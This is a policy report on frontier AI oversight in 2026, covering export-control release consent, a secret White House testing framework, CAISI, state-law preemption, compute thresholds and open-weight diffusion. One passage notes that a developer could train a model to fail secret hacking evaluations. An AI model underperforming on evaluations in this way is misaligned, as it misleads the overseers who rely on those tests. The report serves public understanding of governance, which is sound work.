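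Companies also have limited ways to appeal. The 2018 law exempts export control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency in court, though a company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It can also appeal within the department to the under secretary, Kessler, but he works for the official who signed the letter.

A government can achieve a lot before a judge rules, which a Just Security essay underestimated when the June order came out. The essay predicted that the courts would immediately stop any compulsory permit system without plausible statutory backing. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon took six months to reach a final ruling in the trial court, and a frontier model may be out of date by then. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon twice, but this time it complied and negotiated.

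The consent covered little besides release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have needed it to train the models, and Anthropic's American staff could keep using Fable and Mythos while the public could not. The letter did limit internal use by foreign employees, which Rozenshtein warned might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The method also does little to control open-weight models, because published technology is exempt.

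### The framework nobody can read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

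Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September, it narrowed the request to the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software weaknesses. On 30 October, the government refused to produce the key documents, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

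The White House withheld all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, on its framework for reviewing AI before release. The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the exemptions the government claimed for that document, which cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and internal or legally privileged discussion.

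It is reasonable to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer could train a model to fail them and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government. Those risks are a poor reason to hide who may apply, how long a review lasts or which official decides. The exemption for internal discussion also doesn't fit a finished policy well, since it mainly protects advice and drafts.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic matters that were still unknown in October, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may also share them with foreign governments. Conner's earlier article describes a possible abuse in which an administration could secretly name its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not rule it out without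 a published list.

### Who tests the models?

The government's main civilian testing group is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release since 2024, and many of the other leading developers agreed to do the same in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

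These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a launch. It has also had little funding. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, while Britain started its own with £100 million. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models are covered. It knows far more about hacking than CAISI does but works mostly in secret.

Kessler told the House hearing that his bureau did not do the technical assessment of Fable, and pointed to CAISI. If CAISI judged the safeguards inadequate on 12 June, it is hard to explain why it later praised those safeguards. Even a short public summary of the findings might have settled which side was right.

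Ball and Kevin Frazier have suggested that developers voluntarily agree to give CAISI access to models with new abilities a few weeks before release. The James Madison Institute likes this plan because it needs no new law. The institute also fears that any power to block releases would "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. But if a company ignored a serious warning under a purely voluntary plan, the government's only recourse would be to use a law such as the export statute again.

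### The attempt to override the states

While the administration was building an informal system of AI oversight, it was also trying to remove state AI laws. Congress had declined to block those laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order cites the patchwork of state rules facing companies as one problem, according to DWT (2025), a law firm. Baker Botts, another firm, stresses that the order does not cancel any state law. Instead, the order told agencies to challenge such laws in court, issue guidance on how existing federal statutes apply and attach conditions to federal funding. The Justice Department set up a task force for the lawsuits on 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department had until 11 March to list "onerous" state laws, and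 Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* identifies Colorado's and California's as the likely main targets.

A patchwork of state laws burdens a small company that sells software in every state. The complaint is weaker against the frontier statutes, which apply mostly to a few rich developers and have similar requirements. Trump's order did not stop the states from acting. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, and Illinois passed its stricter law in July. No court is publicly known to have struck down any of the three frontier statutes.

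If the administration had succeeded, the public would have lost the safety frameworks that California makes companies publish. The federal framework could not have replaced them, because it is secret.

### What the company leaders propose

Amodei asked for a licensing power shortly before the government used something like one on his company. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

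Hassabis and Altman published plans of their own within five weeks. Like Amodei, they want independent testing of frontier models before release, and a single American-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the three disagree about how much power the federal government should have. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that can block a release. A president would find it harder to misuse a body outside the government, but such a body would need legal authority to compel an unwilling company.

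In November Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. He also proposed that the government be able to block risky training, and that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These last two measures would cover training and internal use, which the June order barely covers. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

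Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of its regulator and using it against competitors or the public. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and the agency would probably have to hire many of its experts from the companies it regulates. A power to restrict dangerous models could also be hardest on open-weight developers, who compete with Anthropic by giving models away.

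The waiting period doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture well, however, because it would apply to whoever had just built a much stronger model, and slower competitors could use those two or three months to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to propose it. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers and barring officials from moving straight into jobs at the companies. The charge also doesn't settle who should decide whether a model is safe to release, a decision the commerce secretary made in June.

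### The next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judges that strong legislation is now much more likely, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. Some Republicans might provide them, since members of both parties at the July hearing questioned how Kessler's bureau was using its powers.

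Conner wants a law that lets the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, as long as it discloses the decision and the company can challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule the restriction. He describes two existing bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. The law Conner wants would confirm much of the power the administration has already used, so Trump might have less reason to veto it than a bill that only limited him.

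Congress can act on the secrecy sooner, because a committee can subpoena documents without the president's signature. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not apply to requests from Congress, but the White House could still claim executive privilege and fight the subpoena in court for months.

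## Is AI research too scattered and secret to oversee?

A new law on frontier AI would achieve little if officials could not find the research it covered. Scherer, the lawyer who wrote in 2016 of a "regulatory vacuum", explained in detail why they might not find it, but argued that they could still regulate AI.

### Four features of AI research

Older technological dangers, such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals, came from expensive plants whose staff had to work on site. A regulator could easily tell who was creating the danger and where. Scherer thought that AI research differed in four ways:

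- **Discreet:** it needs little visible infrastructure. Anyone with an ordinary computer and an internet connection can contribute from a garage or a dorm room.
- **Diffuse:** people far apart can work on the same component without belonging to the same organisation. On one day in April 2015, nine people made 19 changes to scikit-learn, a free machine learning library. Their profiles placed them in at least four countries.
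- **Discrete:** people make the parts separately, without coordinating. Someone who helps write a library often cannot know who will use it later.
- **Opaque:** outsiders may be unable to see how the finished system works. A car has about 30,000 parts, but mechanics understand how they fit together. A flaw in an AI system might escape even the companies that build on it.

Each feature makes prior approval harder. An agency cannot inspect a laboratory it cannot find, and it has little power over contributors in other countries. It may be unable to predict which systems a component will be used in, or to recognise a dangerous design. A company that dislikes the rules can also move its programmers abroad cheaply. Lawsuits after an accident are also difficult, because a court has to choose among many contributors who could not have foreseen the harm.

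Scherer nevertheless thought regulation was possible. Courts already divide liability among the suppliers of a faulty car, so separately made parts are a familiar legal problem. A law could reduce opacity by making companies publish their code, or by rewarding those that do. As for the other two features, he predicted that large companies would do most of the work, even though scattered amateurs could also build AI. Large companies were already buying AI businesses, and Google alone had made more than a dozen AI and robotics acquisitions in 2013 and 2014.

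The prediction was right, since companies now make nearly all notable models. A commentary from IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, agrees that big companies are easier to regulate but adds that they have considerable lobbying power.

His plan to limit the liability of developers who get their systems certified depends on the same prediction. The legislature would set the certifying agency's aims, and courts would decide who pays for harm. Strict liability for uncertified systems threatens only people with money to lose, so a student with a laptop could ignore it.

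The plan would have worked well for the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was still testing the models, which presumably would not yet have had certificates, so Hugging Face could have claimed its losses without proving that OpenAI was careless. The plan would work much less well for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns.

### What a frontier training run needs

Scherer took one premise from *Accelerating AI* (2010) by John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University. McGinnis wrote that "institutions no richer than colleges" do AI research, and that people could even do it in a garage. A nuclear bomb requires large plants and can be built in only a few ways, whereas many routes might lead to human-level AI. He concluded that nobody could verify a treaty against such research and that a country would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents. Scherer thought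 McGinnis had overstated the resources needed, because free software had made AI research cheaper still.

They were right about much of the research of their time. Training AlexNet in 2012 took only two graphics cards. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

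Developers rarely publish what their training runs cost, but the cost can be roughly estimated. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 leading chips of 2024 for about three months. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $420 million. Harvard, one of the world's richest universities, had revenue of about $6.7 billion in 2025, so this one run would take 6% of it, before any spending on experiments, data or salaries. A cluster of that size is also hard to hide because of the electricity and cooling it needs.

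A frontier training run therefore needs the kind of infrastructure that McGinnis associated with bombs. His premise still holds for basic research and for models somewhat behind the frontier. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run for its V3 model at less than $6 million. Many universities could afford that, though the figure excludes earlier experiments.

### Models that anyone can download

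Capabilities spread beyond the companies that first pay to develop them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

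Other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have not seen. Even ten months is a short time to prepare for a dangerous ability.

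Training large models remains visible even when the weights are released, because developers such as Moonshot and Amazon are companies with offices and data centres. After the release, however, the work becomes as discreet and diffuse as Scherer feared. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A few chips are enough to run a frontier model, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy has been deleted. Modifying a model by fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

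Oversight of an open-weight model therefore has to happen before its release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot did some of this itself by measuring the model's ability to write working attacks on software and reducing it before publishing the weights. That is encouraging from a developer outside the reach of American law, but someone with the weights could try to train the ability back in.

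### How long a compute threshold lasts

Capabilities also spread as training takes less compute, and laws that use compute to decide which developers they cover become less effective. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated a better-known figure for Epoch AI: the cost of running a finished model to reach a given test score falls 13-fold a year. This affects who can afford to use a capability, not who can train a model that has it. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a score is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

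Suppose a capability first takes C FLOP to train, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, it takes C / r^t FLOP. It reaches a threshold T when t = log(C/T) / log(r). The table applies this formula to a capability that first takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The last column assumes that chips still cost $2 an hour to rent.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Below the American threshold (10^26 FLOP) after | Below the European threshold (10^25 FLOP) after | Within a $5 million budget after |
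|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 37 months | 48 months |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 18 months | 23 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 10 months | 13 months |

A college that could not train a frontier model today could thus afford to reproduce that model's abilities in one to four years. A fixed threshold would still be a reasonable way to monitor the newest models, provided developers kept using at least as much compute, but it would do little to contain a particular danger.

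Governments can lower a threshold as methods improve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends a review at least once a year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes how a regulator can revise the threshold or a fixed rule can change it automatically.

A rule that lowered the threshold automatically would need a reliable estimate of how fast the compute required for a given capability is falling, and present estimates differ 20-fold. To keep covering what 10^26 FLOP achieves now, the threshold in two years would need to be about 10^25 FLOP at the slow rate, or about 3 × 10^22 at the fast one. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million, which few organisations would attempt. A run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $39,000, so a threshold at that level would cover many university groups and start-ups.

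A threshold may also need to rise. If software companies have fixed the flaws that a 2026 model could exploit, a 2028 model with the same skill is less dangerous. Such fixes are less likely to help against biological weapons, because people cannot remove the body's weaknesses the way they fix flaws in software.

Training compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's abilities. A model may do better if it reasons for longer before answering, and distillation can pass a large model's abilities to a small one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's judgement that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker is right that compute is a poor measure of danger. But officials can learn before a training run starts how much compute it will use, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once it exists, so compute is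 more useful for deciding which developers to examine than for deciding what to forbid.

### Review boards and the problem of evasion

The review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed in 2012 would have assessed projects earlier, at the proposal stage. Experts would have judged whether a project concerned a limited task or might lead to AGI, and those that might lead to AGI could have lost their funding or been banned.

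Such a board would probably have missed the most important case, the Transformer, because its inventors presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages, which looks like a limited task. McGinnis had already argued that even willing scientists could not predict which discoveries would matter. He was replying to Bill Joy, formerly the chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted scientists to swear not to work on AI that could displace humanity. A board that reviewed large training runs would have an easier job, because there are few of them and their purpose is usually plain. But it would have to sit inside companies, and that would require a law.

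Another old objection is that regulation helps those who evade it. According to LessWrong, Kaushal and Nolan argued in 2015 that regulation would give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt it. McGinnis feared that it would empower "the worst nations on earth". All three preferred public funding to regulation. McGinnis wanted expert panels, like those that award medical research grants, to fund AI that would not harm people. Kaushal and Nolan suggested an "AI Manhattan Project" for projects that met certain criteria. Grants can pay for useful safety research, but they give the government little control over companies that raise billions from investors.

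Frontier developers would find it hard to evade oversight within one country, for the same reasons that a government would find it hard to run a secret project. Developers in rival countries are a more serious problem because they can openly ignore American law.

How much this matters depends on how long a rule delays companies. Notifying a regulator takes almost no time. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which could use up most of the 93-day gap Raschka measured between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models. The real lead is probably longer, because the American companies have stronger unreleased models. The objection is therefore serious against long delays that only one country imposes, but weak against disclosure or inspection.

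An international agreement could remove the advantage of evasion, and it would be easier to verify than McGinnis expected. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the chips' combined computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspecting a rival's military data centres would be harder, as would counting smuggled chips.

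### What oversight would cost

The kinds of work differ greatly in how easily officials could watch them.

| Work | Can officials find it? | What oversight would take | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research on small systems | Seldom | Reviewing proposals and questioning researchers | Less academic freedom, for little protection |
| Frontier training runs | Yes | Chip records and inspectors at a few dozen organisations | Inspectors' pay and some delay |
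| Internal use of frontier models | Only with access to the company | Resident inspectors, activity records and protected whistleblowers | A risk of leaking trade secrets |
| Running or modifying open-weight models | Hardly ever | Monitoring small groups of chips everywhere | Surveillance of ordinary businesses and individuals |

The cost of oversight is not a good reason to leave frontier training and internal use unwatched. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends a little under $1 billion a year. An AI regulator with the same budget would cost about 1% of the $100 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had by July 2026. Hiring inspectors who understand the models would be harder than funding the regulator, because the companies pay such people far more than a government does.

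Stopping AI progress would take much more than monitoring it. Barnett describes an international ban on training models with more than a set amount of compute, with most AI chips kept in monitored data centres. To last more than a few months, the ban would probably also need restrictions on research, because better methods would let people train dangerous models below the limit. Governments might have to keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Even these measures would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

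New methods could also make training runs harder to find. Companies and smaller groups are publishing ways to split a run across many distant clusters, each of which might be too small to attract attention. If these methods work for frontier models, officials will have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, and training those models will start to resemble the scattered research that Scherer described.

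### Preparing for models that nobody controls

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want defences that do not depend on controlling the models, and they call resilience "the most neglected component today". Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Ways to build it include repairing software faster, checking orders for synthetic DNA and preparing hospitals to treat patients while their computers are down.

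These measures work whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or a downloaded model that has been modified. Many also help against attacks that don't involve AI. They avoid interventions that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* considers extraordinary, such as restrictions on what companies can release.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that how quickly people and organisations change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. This is plausible for medicine or office work, but less reassuring about attacks, because a criminal can adopt a new model in an afternoon while the hospital they target waits months for approval to update its software. Some dangers also leave little time to recover. A new virus could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine.

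Oversight of frontier AI can make resilience more effective by providing early warning. If inspectors inside a company found that a new model could break into a common kind of software, they could alert its maintainers. By current estimates, the maintainers would have roughly three to ten months after the model's public release before anyone could download an equally capable one, and longer if the company first kept the model internal.
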